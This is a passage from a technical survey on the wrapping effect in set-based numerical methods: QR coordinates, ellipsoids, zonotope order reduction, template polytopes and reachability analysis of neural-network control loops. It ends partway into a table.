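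The solver must recompute Q at every step. *Computer-Assisted Proofs* presents the method for a constant matrix T with a single factorisation T = QR, which makes the matrix RQ in the new coordinates. For a rotation, R is the identity and RQ is the same rotation, so a solver that kept these coordinates fixed would not reduce the wrapping.

QR also works well on Neumaier's matrix. After two steps from a square with half-width 1, an upright box drawn around the QR rectangle has half-widths of 24.0 and 26.1, almost the same as those of the tightest possible box. The true set is a sliver, so a rectangle aligned with it fits closely. New errors cause no problem either, because Qᵀ never lengthens a vector.

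Nedialkov and Jackson explain this success by analysing stability. Without the sorting, QᵀTAⱼ equals R, and taking absolute values does not change the spectral radius of a triangular matrix. The standard algorithm for computing eigenvalues uses the same repeated factorisation, so if T is fixed and its eigenvalues all differ in magnitude, the diagonal entries of R approach those magnitudes. In the long run, the error box then grows at the same rate as the true set.

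### A sequence on which QR fails

Kühn found a simple sequence of maps in the plane for which the QR rectangles grow exponentially, although the true set keeps returning to its original shape. Sₓ shears the plane along the x-axis, sending (x, y) to (x + y, y), and S_y shears it along the y-axis, sending (x, y) to (x, x + y). D doubles x. The sequence repeats Sₓ, Sₓ⁻¹, D, S_y, S_y⁻¹, D⁻¹, so every six steps cancel. The table follows a square with half-width 1, with no new errors added at any step.

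| Step | Map | Half-lengths of the true set | Half-lengths of the QR rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | Sₓ | slanted | 2.12 and 0.71 |
| 2 | Sₓ⁻¹ | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | D | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 4 | S_y | slanted | 4.24 and 1.41 |
| 5 | S_y⁻¹ | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| 6 | D⁻¹ | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

The first shear slants the square, and the solver encloses it in a rectangle aligned with its longest edge. When the next map undoes the shear, the extra area remains, and the rectangle is now twice as tall as the square. D then stretches the rectangle sideways, and the second pair of shears doubles its width in the same way. After D⁻¹, the enclosure is a square twice as wide as the original. The radius therefore grows like 2^(n/6) over n steps, or by a factor of about 10⁵⁰ in 1,000 steps. Upright boxes grow even faster, by a factor of about 9.9 every six steps.

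In this example, the sorting causes the exponential growth. If the solver always processed the columns in their original order, one half-width would stay at 1 and the other would increase by 2.5 every six steps, reaching 416 after 996 steps. Aligning the rectangle with the longest edge adds the least surplus area in each step but gives a worse result over many steps. The parallelepiped method also handles this sequence well, because Aⱼ returns to the identity every six steps and is never close to singular, so neither method is always better.

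Kühn's maps change from step to step, as the linear approximation of a nonlinear system does along its path. He still describes QR as very effective for pure rotations, but he expects its overestimation to grow linearly on average problems, and he developed a zonotope-based method to reduce it.

Both coordinate methods also rely on the new errors being small. For a nonlinear system, Kühn suggests using the midpoint of the range of derivative matrices as T and adding the remaining variation to the error term, which then grows with the square of the set's radius. In his example, the Hénon map, x enters through the term −2.4x². An uncertainty of ±10⁻⁶ in x produces an error of at most 2.4·10⁻¹², but an uncertainty of ±0.1 can produce an error of 0.024, about a quarter of the uncertainty itself. A solver that starts from a large set therefore has to wrap large errors from the first step, however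 well it chooses its coordinates.

### Ellipsoids

Some researchers used ellipsoids instead of flat-sided sets. William Kahan proposed ellipsoidal error bounds in the 1960s, and Neumaier returned to them in 1993. Every invertible linear map sends an ellipsoid to another ellipsoid, so rotations, shears and stretches cause no wrapping error.

The loss comes from adding new errors, because the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. Suppose the set is an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.01, and the new error is a disc of radius 0.0001. The sum extends to 1.0001 in the long direction and 0.0101 in the short one. An enclosing ellipse that fits exactly in the short direction must extend to about 1.005 in the long direction, an increase of 50 times the disc's radius. An ellipse that extends less in the long direction must be wider in the short one.

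In *Error bounds for initial value problems by optimization*, Fazal and Neumaier describe a more recent method of this type. It first computes an approximate solution u(t) and a matrix U(t) that sets the shape of the ellipsoid, then bounds the length of U(t)(y(t) − u(t)) for every true solution y(t). To find how fast this length can grow, it solves an optimisation problem for each piece of the time span. The matrix U follows the flow much as the inverse of Aⱼ does in the parallelepiped method, so it too can become nearly singular. Fazal and Neumaier add a correction term to prevent this and choose its parameters by hand for each problem.

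If the initial set is a box, the method must also first enclose it in an ellipsoid. In n dimensions, their initial ellipsoid is √n times as wide as the box in every coordinate. They report that their tighter bounds make up for this extra width in all but the simplest problems. But their prototype searches for the worst case from many starting points and may miss it, so its bounds are not fully rigorous.

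### Multiplying matrices in pairs

Gambill and Skeel (1988) changed the order of multiplication rather than the shape of the sets. After k steps, the solver needs the product Tₖ⋯T₂T₁, in which every matrix carries a small interval error. Multiplying one matrix at a time enlarges the earliest error at each of the k steps. Gambill and Skeel instead multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Each error then passes through only about log₂ k multiplications, hence the name logarithmic reduction.

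As long as the errors remain small, multiplying two rotation matrices with equal errors increases the error by a factor of at most 2√2. Multiplying 1,024 matrices in pairs takes ten rounds, so the error grows by a factor of at most about 33,000. Multiplying 45-degree rotations one at a time can instead enlarge the first error by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁴.

A solver needs the matrices before it can multiply them in pairs, but in a nonlinear system they depend on the trajectory. *Certifying trajectories of dynamical systems* (van der Hoeven, 2025) therefore computes the whole trajectory numerically first, without guarantees. The method then picks a candidate enclosure for each point on the trajectory, computes the matrices over these enclosures and multiplies them in pairs. If the resulting error bounds fit inside the candidates, an induction over the steps proves all the candidates correct.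 Otherwise, the method enlarges them and tries again. Much of this checking can run in parallel, whereas a solver that advances one enclosure at a time must finish each step before starting the next.

The approach suits narrow enclosures around a single trajectory. In Kühn's experiments, pairwise multiplication performed well for small sets but poorly once their radius exceeded about 10⁻⁷, which he attributes to the interval matrix products. He also found that its accuracy depends on the angle of rotation, using a system that rotates the state at each step and shrinks it by 2 to 3 percent. At 27 and 33 degrees the bounds shrank markedly over 5,000 steps, but at 30 degrees they did not follow the decay. Repeatedly doubling 30 degrees gives 60, 120, 240 and 480 degrees, none of which is close to a multiple of 90 degrees, where taking absolute values would not widen the bounds. When Kühn widened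 the shrinkage range to 2 to 4 percent, the errors at 30 degrees grew strongly.

### What current solvers keep and change

Zhang and Yap (2026), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, find that all validated solvers, including those based on Taylor models, still use Moore's division of each step into a crude and an accurate stage. They also report that experts regard Lohner's QR method as the best technique against wrapping. Lohner implemented it in his program AWA, and Florian Bünger has since written a version for INTLAB, an interval package for MATLAB.

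Solvers have changed both stages around this core. In the crude stage, Zhang and Yap use a test with several Taylor terms, similar to an earlier one by Nedialkov and colleagues. For u̇ = −λu, a test of order 20 can succeed with steps of up to about 8/λ, compared with 1/λ for Moore's test. In the accurate stage, the solver VNODE-LP replaces the Taylor series with a Hermite–Obreschkoff formula, which uses derivatives at both ends of the step. Fazal and Neumaier credit Nedialkov with showing that this formula has a smaller error and better stability than the Taylor series at the same order and step length.

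Zhang and Yap deliberately omit the QR method to find out how far other techniques can go. They rely on the logarithmic norm, which bounds how fast neighbouring solutions can separate. For a matrix J of partial derivatives, it is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. If it is at most μ throughout the region the solutions cross, the distance between any two solutions is multiplied by at most e^(μt) in time t. An enclosing ball of radius r around one solution therefore becomes a ball of radius re^(μt), which shrinks if μ is negative. Where μ is positive, Zhang and Yap replace each variable by a power of itself, chosen so that the transformed system has a lower μ.

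Their algorithm takes a target width for the final enclosure and may shrink the initial box to reach it. They prove that it always halts if the solutions exist for the whole time span, and they know of no such proof for earlier validated solvers. A user who needs a result for the entire initial box can turn the shrinking off if a sufficiently narrow final enclosure exists.

The logarithmic norm gives an exact bound for Moore's spring, where J + Jᵀ = 0 and a ball keeps its radius. The bound is much too loose for the coasting car, whose position uncertainty grows only linearly with time. There μ is 1/2, so after ten seconds the bound has grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, although a factor of about 10 would be enough.

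Boxes, parallelepipeds and ellipsoids are also convex, meaning they contain the line segment between any two of their points. A nonlinear system can bend a box into a crescent, and any convex set that encloses the crescent must also include the hollow between its tips. Neher and colleagues note that better coordinates cannot remove this excess.

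## Why do zonotopes wrap less, and what does limiting their size cost?

A parallelepiped can rotate with the system without loss, but an axis-aligned box of new errors doesn't fit into it, so the solver has to enlarge one shape to cover the other. A zonotope avoids this by keeping the edges of both shapes.

### Centre and generators

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators. It contains every point

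c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, where each βᵢ lies between −1 and 1.

Kühn draws a zonotope by sweeping its centre back and forth along the first generator to form a line segment, then sweeping that segment along the second to form a parallelogram, and the parallelogram along a third to form a hexagon. In the plane, each generator in a new direction adds two sides. A box is a zonotope whose n generators are parallel to the axes, and a parallelepiped is one with n generators in any independent directions. All zonotopes are convex and symmetric about their centre, although constrained, hybrid and polynomial zonotopes relax these restrictions.

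Each step of a linear system applies a matrix and a Minkowski sum, and both operations are exact for zonotopes. Since M(c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ) = Mc + β₁Mg₁ + … + βₚMgₚ, a tool applies a matrix M by multiplying the centre and every generator by M. To form a Minkowski sum, it adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators. A rotated or sheared zonotope therefore needs no new enclosure and carries no surplus space into the next step. To bound each variable, the tool sums the absolute values of the generators entry by entry, which gives the half-widths of the smallest axis-aligned box containing the zonotope.

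General polytopes are also closed under both operations, but they can soon have too many vertices to be manageable. *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006) gives a formula for the number of vertices that can arise. In 10 dimensions, it exceeds 10²⁰ after 99 steps, whereas a zonotope that starts as a box and gains one box of errors per step then has 1,000 generators. In *Zonotope Bundles for the Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets*, Althoff and Krogh timed both on random linear systems. In four dimensions, a step took 14.8 seconds on average with polytopes and about a millisecond with zonotopes. In 1,000 dimensions, a zonotope step still took only about five seconds.

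However, the list of generators keeps growing. If each step adds a box of new errors in n dimensions, it adds n generators, and the next step has to multiply all of them again. A run of 1,000 steps takes about 500,000 products of n-by-n matrices, compared with 1,000 for a set of fixed size. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, note that the running time of zonotope algorithms depends strongly on the order, which is the number of generators divided by n. Tools therefore limit the order. When a zonotope exceeds the limit, they replace it with a larger one that has fewer generators, which is called order reduction.

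### Boxing the surplus generators

Antoine Girard proposed a widely used reduction rule in 2005, which Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues write out in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022). To reach order ρ, the tool keeps (ρ − 1)n generators and encloses the sum of the others in the smallest upright box, which needs only n generators. It scores each generator by the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest of them, and boxes those with the lowest scores. In the plane, the score is the smaller of the two absolute entries. A generator parallel to an axis scores zero, and boxing it loses nothing.

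For example, suppose each step rotates the plane by 30 degrees and adds an error box of half-width 0.01. The initial set is a square of half-width 1, and the limit is order 2, or four generators. The first step reaches this limit, and the second produces six generators:

| Origin | Generators | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Initial square, rotated by 60° | (0.5, 0.866) and (−0.866, 0.5) | 0.5 |
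| First error, rotated by 30° | (0.00866, 0.005) and (−0.005, 0.00866) | 0.005 |
| New error | (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) | 0 |

The tool keeps the first two generators and replaces the other four with an axis-aligned box. The absolute values of those four generators' components add up to 0.00866 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.02366 in each direction, so the box's generators are (0.02366, 0) and (0, 0.02366).

This reduction does not change the half-widths of the upright box around the whole zonotope, because they depend only on the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries. But after the next rotation, boxing the errors again widens them by a factor of 1.366. This is the wrapping effect, but it applies only to the boxed generators. The initial square, which is about 40 times as large, still rotates exactly.

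The next table gives the half-width of the smallest upright box around the set for different limits:

| Limit on the order | After one turn | After two turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a new box at every step) | 43.3 | 1,831 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| None | 1.15 | 1.30 |

Order 3 loses no precision because a square rotated in steps of 30 degrees has only three orientations. Every third step turns an old error upright again, so the rule can merge it exactly with the new error. With steps of 1 degree there are 90 orientations, so merging without loss in the same way requires order 90.

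At order 2, the set grows slowly for the first turn and a half. By then the boxed errors are as large as the generators of the original square, and the rule starts boxing both pairs, each in about half of the steps. Wrapping is then no longer confined to small generators, and the whole set grows by a factor of about 2.5 per turn.

### Kühn's cascade reduction

Kühn had already analysed this problem in 1998. He groups the generators into m blocks of n and asks which block to enclose in a box. With two blocks, the intuitive rule of always boxing the smaller one together with the new error makes both grow exponentially. The boxed block grows until it overtakes the other, which then becomes the smaller one and is boxed instead. Because the rule treats the two blocks alike, it boxes each of them every second step on average.

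His remedy, the cascade reduction, treats the blocks differently. The first block collects new errors, and the second holds most of the set. After applying the map to both, the tool compares the size of the first block plus the new error with the size of the second:

- If the first block plus the new error is no larger, the tool boxes these two together and leaves the second block exact.
- If it is larger, the tool boxes everything, stores the result in the second block and empties the first. Kühn calls this a complete reduction.

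The simplest case is a map that leaves every point where it is, with a new error box of half-width 1 at each step. The blocks are then boxes with these half-widths:

| Step | First block | Second block | Complete reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | yes |

Complete reductions happen at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so there are only nine in the first 1,000 steps. This map causes no wrapping, and the table shows only the timing of the reductions. Under a rotation, complete reductions happen more often because boxing at every step makes the first block grow exponentially. The first block then overtakes the second in a time roughly proportional to the logarithm of the second block's size.

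This explains the growth rate that Kühn proves. Each complete reduction multiplies the size of the set by at most some constant, so after r of them the size is at most exponential in r. The number of steps before the next one is roughly proportional to r, so the total number of steps n is proportional to r². The overestimation therefore grows like exp(c√n) rather than exp(cn). With m blocks, the first m − 1 form a smaller cascade, so the last block is reduced even less often, and n is proportional to rᵐ.

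The theorem makes two assumptions: every new error has size at most δ, and every product of consecutive maps has norm at most M, however many maps it contains. Under these assumptions, after n steps the Hausdorff distance between the reduced zonotope and the one without any reduction is at most

δ · c₁ · exp(c₂ n^(1/m)),

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n. The Hausdorff distance measures how far the larger set extends beyond the smaller one. To get a feeling for the formula, suppose c₂ were 1 for every m, although it actually changes with m. After 1,000 steps, the exponential would be about 5·10¹³ for two blocks, 22,000 for three and 7 for ten.

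Both assumptions limit where the theorem applies. Rotations satisfy the bound on products, but unstable systems do not, and neither does the coasting car, because repeated shears lengthen some vectors without limit. For a nonlinear system, the new errors depend on the size of the enclosure, so we cannot assume they stay below δ. The proof also counts the initial set as the first error, so δ must be at least as large as that set. The theorem compares the reduced enclosure with the unreduced one, but does not bound how far the unreduced one is from the true set. Kühn gives a version of the algorithm that accounts for rounding errors, but he does not know whether the theorem holds for it.

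The method nevertheless performed well in his experiments. On the sequence of six maps that defeats the QR method, he added an error of 10⁻¹⁰ at every step and ran the cascade for 1,000 steps. With ten blocks, the overestimation was too small to see in his plot. With three blocks, the enclosure jumped in size around steps 400, 550 and 800, when the tool boxed the largest block. On the Hénon map, starting from a radius of 10⁻¹⁴, the enclosure lasted more than 33,000 steps with 15 blocks.

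Time and memory per step are proportional to m, and Kühn considers values between 3 and 15 typical. According to his abstract, a high enough order can make the wrapping effect "arbitrarily small", but it doesn't remove the intrinsic growth of the true set. Because of that growth, additional blocks soon stopped helping in a test on an unstable orbit of the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection with chaotic behaviour.

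### Linear systems without wrapping

For one class of systems, a tool can avoid the wrapping effect altogether with a fixed amount of memory for the sets it propagates. These are linear time-invariant systems, in which every step applies the same matrix Φ and adds an unknown input from the same set U:

Ωₖ₊₁ = ΦΩₖ ⊕ U.

Le Guernic and colleagues trace the problem to the alternation of the two operations. The Minkowski sum makes the set more complicated, which forces the tool to simplify it, and the next multiplication amplifies the error of that simplification. They separate the operations by writing out the recursion:

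Ωₖ = ΦᵏΩ₀ ⊕ U ⊕ ΦU ⊕ Φ²U ⊕ … ⊕ Φᵏ⁻¹U.

The tool keeps three sets and updates them at every step:

- X starts as the initial set Ω₀, and each step multiplies it by Φ.
- V starts as U, and each step multiplies it by Φ.
- S starts as the single point 0, and each step adds the current V to it before multiplying V by Φ.

The reachable set is X ⊕ S. Multiplication doesn't increase the number of generators, so X and V never need reducing. S grows, but the tool never multiplies it. The tool can therefore add the smallest box around V to S, instead of V itself, and no later step will amplify the surplus. For the 30-degree rotation, the errors then contribute 0.01 times 1, 1.366, 1.366, 1 and so on, which gives the exact half-width of 1.15 after one turn.

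The result is always the smallest axis-aligned box around the true set, because the box around a Minkowski sum equals the sum of the boxes around its parts. The method uses |Φⁱ|, whereas repeated boxing uses |Φ|ⁱ. For 100 steps in 200 dimensions, Le Guernic and colleagues report 131 seconds and 3.69 megabytes with boxes. Keeping S as an exact zonotope took 136 seconds and 133 megabytes, so boxing mainly saves memory. Althoff and Krogh use the same separation for continuous-time systems and note that it also works for unstable ones.

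The scheme needs the same matrix at every step. The sum for step k + 1 then contains all the terms of the sum for step k plus one new term, ΦᵏU, so the tool can keep the old total. If the matrices differ, an error from step j has been multiplied by Φₖ⋯Φⱼ₊₁ by step k, and the next step multiplies each of these products by Φₖ₊₁. A boxed total would have to be multiplied by Φₖ₊₁ too, which causes wrapping. If all the matrices are known in advance, the tool can recompute the sum for each step, building the products backwards from the last matrix. The number of matrix products then grows with the square of the number of steps.

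A tool that analyzes a nonlinear system step by step cannot do even this, because each matrix depends on the enclosure from the previous step. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues write in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that no wrapping-free algorithm exists for nonlinear systems.

Tools for linear systems have since refined the scheme. The 2022 method of Wetzlinger and colleagues applies order reduction only to the accumulated inputs. No later step multiplies these inputs, so the reduction errors only add up, and the method can keep the total distance from the exact reachable set below a limit the user chooses. It can also use this distance to compute a set inside the reachable set, and use that set to prove that a system is unsafe. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*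 (2026) still uses classical order reduction, but it sometimes replaces an explicit Minkowski sum with support functions. A support function gives how far a set extends in a chosen direction, and for a Minkowski sum, these extents are added.

### Bounding the error of each reduction

Nonlinear systems still require reduction, but we can control how much each reduction enlarges the set. Wetzlinger and colleagues fix the largest acceptable Hausdorff distance between a zonotope and its reduced version, rather than the order, and enclose as many generators in a box as this limit allows. Computing the exact distance is NP-hard in general, so they prove three upper bounds that are easy to compute.

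The simplest bound adds up the lengths of the boxed generators. The second replaces each generator's entries with their absolute values, sets the largest entry to zero, adds the resulting vectors and doubles the length of the sum. The third weights each generator's length by how far it is from being parallel to an axis. For the four generators boxed in the rotation example, the true distance is 0.0087, and the three bounds are 0.040, 0.014 and 0.017, respectively. The first is the loosest here because it also counts the two generators that are already parallel to an axis, and boxing those adds no error. Wetzlinger and colleagues find that the first bound does better on random zonotopes, but that the second does better in reachability analysis, where the tool keeps adding axis-aligned boxes.

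*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) searches for the reduced zonotope by optimisation, minimising an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance. This takes more computation than simpler methods, but the search can start from the result of one of them.

Later steps can amplify the error that each reduction adds, so limiting the error per reduction does not limit the total. Wetzlinger and colleagues point out that shorter time steps may even make the result worse, since they require more reductions. Some newer methods therefore take into account what happens after the reduction. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026), a safety monitor for a simulated robot arm chooses among four reduction methods by trying out sequences of up to five steps. All four methods return a valid enclosure, so a bad prediction can make the set larger than necessary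 but cannot make the monitor miss a violation.

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, replace this search with a formula that looks one step ahead. If the next step applies the matrix M, boxing a generator g costs

‖|M||g|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. This is the amount by which boxing g now will increase the sum of the half-widths after the next step. For a rotation by 45 degrees, boxing (1, 1) costs 1.41, and boxing (1, 0) costs nothing.

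RAZeR compares this loss of precision with that of absorption, another way to remove a generator. Absorption writes the generator as a combination of n kept generators and lengthens each of them enough to cover the removed one. At order 1, the parallelepiped method treats new errors this way, and both methods fail when the kept generators point in almost the same direction.

The tests covered eleven nonlinear problems at four orders, or 44 runs. Pure absorption completed only 9 runs because the sets exploded in the others, while Girard's rule completed 43 and RAZeR all 44. RAZeR took about 10 percent longer on average than the best competing method for each run, and it matched or beat the other methods in 82 percent of cases.

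The benefit of a higher order varied widely between models. On the Laub–Loomis model of a biochemical network with a large initial set, raising the order from 3 to 20 under Girard's rule reduced the final bound on one variable from 1.69 to 0.0605, while the running time rose from 38 to 43 seconds. On a predator–prey model, the same change reduced the bound only from 0.138 to 0.133. On a model of a jet engine at order 3, Girard's rule failed, and pure absorption gave a tighter bound (0.0276) than RAZeR (0.159). Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that RAZeR predicted the next matrix poorly there.

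## Do better templates, coordinates or polytopes prevent wrapping?

A zonotope's generators turn with the system, but their number keeps growing. A template polytope needs only a fixed amount of storage, because the user chooses its m face directions c₁, …, cₘ in advance and the tool then stores one number per face, the offset dᵢ. The polytope is the set of all points x with cᵢ·x ≤ dᵢ for every i, where cᵢ·x is the dot product. A box is the template polytope whose face directions are the positive and negative coordinate axes.

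### One optimisation per face

To advance the set by one step, the tool computes how far its image extends in each face direction:

new dᵢ = max {cᵢ·Φ(x) : x in the old polytope}.

For a linear step Φ(x) = Ax, the quantity cᵢ·Ax equals (Aᵀcᵢ)·x, which is linear in x. Maximising it over a polytope is therefore a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The m maxima give the smallest polytope with the chosen face directions that contains the image.

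Optimising exactly at every step does not prevent wrapping. For a box, the linear program gives the same result as the half-width rule of interval arithmetic, so the boxes that grow 16-fold per turn around Moore's oscillator are already optimal at each step.

The old polytope gives the extent of the set in m directions, but the linear program needs its extent in the direction Aᵀcᵢ. If Aᵀcᵢ = λcⱼ for some template direction cⱼ and some positive λ, the new offset is λdⱼ and the face adds no error. Otherwise the maximum lies at a corner of the polytope, and the true set may not reach that corner.

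### A rotating polygon

A regular polygon shows how much more faces help. Let all m faces be at distance r from the centre, and let each step rotate the plane by an angle δ between 0 and 2π/m. The corners are at distance r/cos(π/m) from the centre, each at an angle of π/m from the two nearest face directions. The rotation brings one corner to within |π/m − δ| of a given face direction, so the new offset of that face is r·cos(π/m − δ)/cos(π/m). Expanding the cosine gives the growth factor per step:

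cos δ + tan(π/m) sin δ.

With four faces, this factor equals the cos δ + sin δ for boxes. With m faces and a small rotation δ per step, it is about 1 + δ tan(π/m). A full turn takes 2π/δ steps, so the growth per turn approaches e^(2π tan(π/m)) as δ shrinks.

| Faces | Largest growth in a single step | Growth per turn, very short steps | Growth over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 535 | 4·10¹³ |
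| 8 | 1.08 | 13.5 | 450,000 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 3.5 | 520 |
| 32 | 1.005 | 1.86 | 22 |
| 64 | 1.001 | 1.36 | 4.7 |

A single 16-sided enclosure is at most 2 percent too wide, but redrawing it at every short step makes it 3.5 times as wide after one turn. With m sides, the width grows by a factor of about e^(20/m) per turn when m is large, so limiting the total growth requires a number of sides proportional to the number of turns. Keeping the excess below 10 percent requires 208 sides for one turn and about 2,070 for ten.

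Starting with unequal offsets does not change the long-run growth rate, because each new offset is a weighted sum of two neighbouring old ones, with nonnegative weights that add up to the growth factor.

Rotating a regular m-sided polygon by exactly 2π/m maps it onto itself, so the rotation causes no wrapping. An octagon therefore doesn't grow if each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees. At 44 degrees per step it grows by 6 percent per full revolution, and at 22.5 degrees by a factor of 3.5.

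A template needs far more faces in higher dimensions. Every direction in the plane is within 22.5 degrees of one of an octagon's eight face directions. Comparing the areas of a sphere and a 22.5-degree cap shows that the same coverage takes at least 27 faces in three dimensions, 679 in six and more than 300,000 in twelve, the number of state variables in a typical quadrotor model. These counts are for a template that must handle rotation in any plane. If we know which pairs of coordinates rotate together, one octagon per pair is enough, or 48 faces in twelve dimensions. A change of coordinates can find these pairs.

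### Boxes in eigenvector coordinates

If a direction c satisfies Aᵀc = λc, each step multiplies the quantity c·x by λ, regardless of the other variables. When A has n independent real eigenvectors, n such quantities describe the whole state. A box in these coordinates maps exactly onto another box, so no wrapping occurs.

For Neumaier's matrix, with eigenvalues 2 and 1/2, p = 3x − 2y doubles at every step and q = 21x − 19y halves. A square with half-width 1 in x and y has half-widths of 5 in p and 40 in q. Converting this box straight back to x and y gives half-widths of 11.7 and 15, so the conversion alone makes the enclosure more than ten times too wide. But this widening happens only once, and in this example the excess lies in the direction that shrinks. After ten steps, the converted box has half-widths of about 6,485 and 7,168, which match the tightest possible box. Drawing a new box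 in x and y at every step gives half-widths of 10¹⁰.

Oscillating systems have complex eigenvalues. In real coordinates, each oscillating mode becomes a two-by-two block that rotates and scales the plane, so a box around the mode's two coordinates wraps. Rauh, Westphal and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential Enclosure Techniques for the Computation of Guaranteed State Enclosures in ValEncIA-IVP*, describe each mode by complex coordinates. If the mode has eigenvalue σ + iω, where σ is its growth rate and ω its frequency, the dynamics multiply the coordinate by e^((σ+iω)t). Their solver encloses each complex coordinate in a disc, and multiplying a disc by a complex number gives another disc. The radius is therefore multiplied by e^(σt), with no wrapping.

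In their first example, σ is −3, ω is 1, and both real variables start in [0.9, 1.1]. Converting the box to discs and back doubles its half-width from 0.1 to 0.2. After that, the enclosure shrinks like e^(−3t), while boxes redrawn at very short steps shrink only like e^(−2t), so the discs give the tighter result after about t = 0.7. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that their early enclosures are much wider than those of VNODE-LP, but their method needs no Taylor coefficients, which makes it attractive for real-time use.

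Rauh and colleagues also tested a warehouse rack feeder with a flexible mast and a linear feedback controller. One of its modes has σ ≈ −96 and ω ≈ 335 per second. Boxes redrawn at very short steps in the real coordinates of this mode would grow like e^(239t), a factor of about 10²⁶ over the simulated quarter of a second. The discs shrink, and the team reports good accuracy with a prototype that ran in real time.

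The complex method fully removes wrapping only if all eigenvalues are distinct. A repeated eigenvalue can leave a triangular block, which can add polynomial but not exponential growth. Eigenvalues that are distinct but close together can have nearly parallel eigenvectors, and converting between coordinates then enlarges the set considerably.

### When the dynamics change

For a nonlinear system, Rauh and colleagues choose the coordinates from the matrix of partial derivatives at the midpoint of the uncertain variables. This matrix varies with the state, so coordinates that separate the modes at one point mix them again elsewhere. Rauh and colleagues state that the transformation does not eliminate wrapping for nonlinear systems. In their nonlinear example, the results were comparable to VNODE-LP's because the linear part dominated.

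A ReLU controller can make the dynamics switch abruptly between linear regions. One example is a mass with position x, velocity v and acceleration −x − 3·max(0, x), where a single neuron supplies the second term. The mass oscillates with angular frequency 1 when x is negative and 2 when x is positive. Half an oscillation takes time π on the negative side and π/2 on the positive side, whatever the amplitude, so every trajectory returns to its starting state after 3π/2.

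Discs rotate without loss in the coordinates (x, v) on the left and in (2x, v) on the right. Suppose a tool uses these ideal coordinates on each side and follows a set so small that all of it crosses x = 0 at nearly the same time. A disc of radius r in (x, v) becomes an ellipse with half-axes 2r and r in (2x, v), so the tool must enclose it in a disc of radius 2r. When the set returns to the left, this disc becomes an ellipse with half-axes r and 2r in (x, v), which again needs a disc of radius 2r. The enclosure's radius therefore doubles every cycle, and after ten cycles it is about 1,000 times too large.

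Keeping the coordinates (x, v) on both sides is even worse, because with very short steps the disc grows by a factor of 10.6 per cycle. Good coordinates for each linear region therefore don't prevent wrapping unless the same coordinates suit every region the loop visits, or the tool converts the set from one region's coordinates to the next without enclosing it again.

### Fixed directions for neural loops

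In 2021, Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, applied template updates to linear plants with neural controllers. The method, known as Reach-LP, computes a new set in three stages:

1. An algorithm called CROWN finds linear functions of the state that bound each control input from below and above over the current set.
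2. For each face, the tool chooses the bound on each input that moves the next state further in that face's direction.
3. The next state's extent in that direction is now at most a linear function of the current state, which the tool maximises with a linear program.

If the current set is a box, a formula replaces the linear program. According to the journal version by Everett and colleagues, this makes the computation about ten times faster.

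The method tracks how the input depends on the state, so it avoids much of the dependency loss. But the user fixes the face directions in advance, and the default directions give a box. Even if the bounds on the network were exact, a loop that rotates the state in very short steps would enlarge boxes 535-fold per full rotation.

Everett and colleagues tighten the result by dividing the initial set into cells, propagating each cell separately and taking the union. This works well against relaxation error, because fewer neurons switch between on and off within a smaller cell. It helps less against wrapping. In a linear loop, the surplus is proportional to the cell's width, so offsetting growth by a factor of 535 in one turn requires about 535 pieces per side, or 286,000 cells in the plane.

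The conference paper reported a tenfold reduction in conservatism compared with Reach-SDP, an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, in half the computation time. The journal version reported a fivefold reduction in 1/150 of the time. Both results include the benefit of dividing the initial set.

### Directions that adapt at each step

In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) let the polytope's face directions follow the dynamics. If Cx ≤ d defines a set and an invertible matrix W maps x to y, then CW⁻¹y ≤ d defines the image, so the rows of CW⁻¹ are its exact face directions. The parallelepiped method uses the same principle, and in both methods the directions can become nearly parallel over many steps.

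A network's weight matrices are usually not square, so Entesari and Fazlyab use the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the inverse. For each ReLU layer, they add faces perpendicular to the axes, because the layer's outputs cannot be negative. They find the directions for the plant and the network separately and combine the two lists. To limit the number of faces, they drop one of any two directions less than about 11 degrees apart.

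However, they compute the offsets for step k from the initial box, not from the previous polytope. They write k copies of the closed loop as one large network and maximise each face's extent over that box. A branch-and-bound search, which repeatedly divides the box and discards parts that cannot contain the maximum, finds the maximum to within a chosen tolerance. No surplus from an earlier enclosure enters the calculation, so this would prevent wrapping even with fixed directions, and the adapted directions only make each reported polytope fit better.

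The experiments used two linear plants with controllers trained to imitate model predictive control, which chooses inputs by optimising over a short future horizon:

| Plant | Method | Optimisations | Time (s) |
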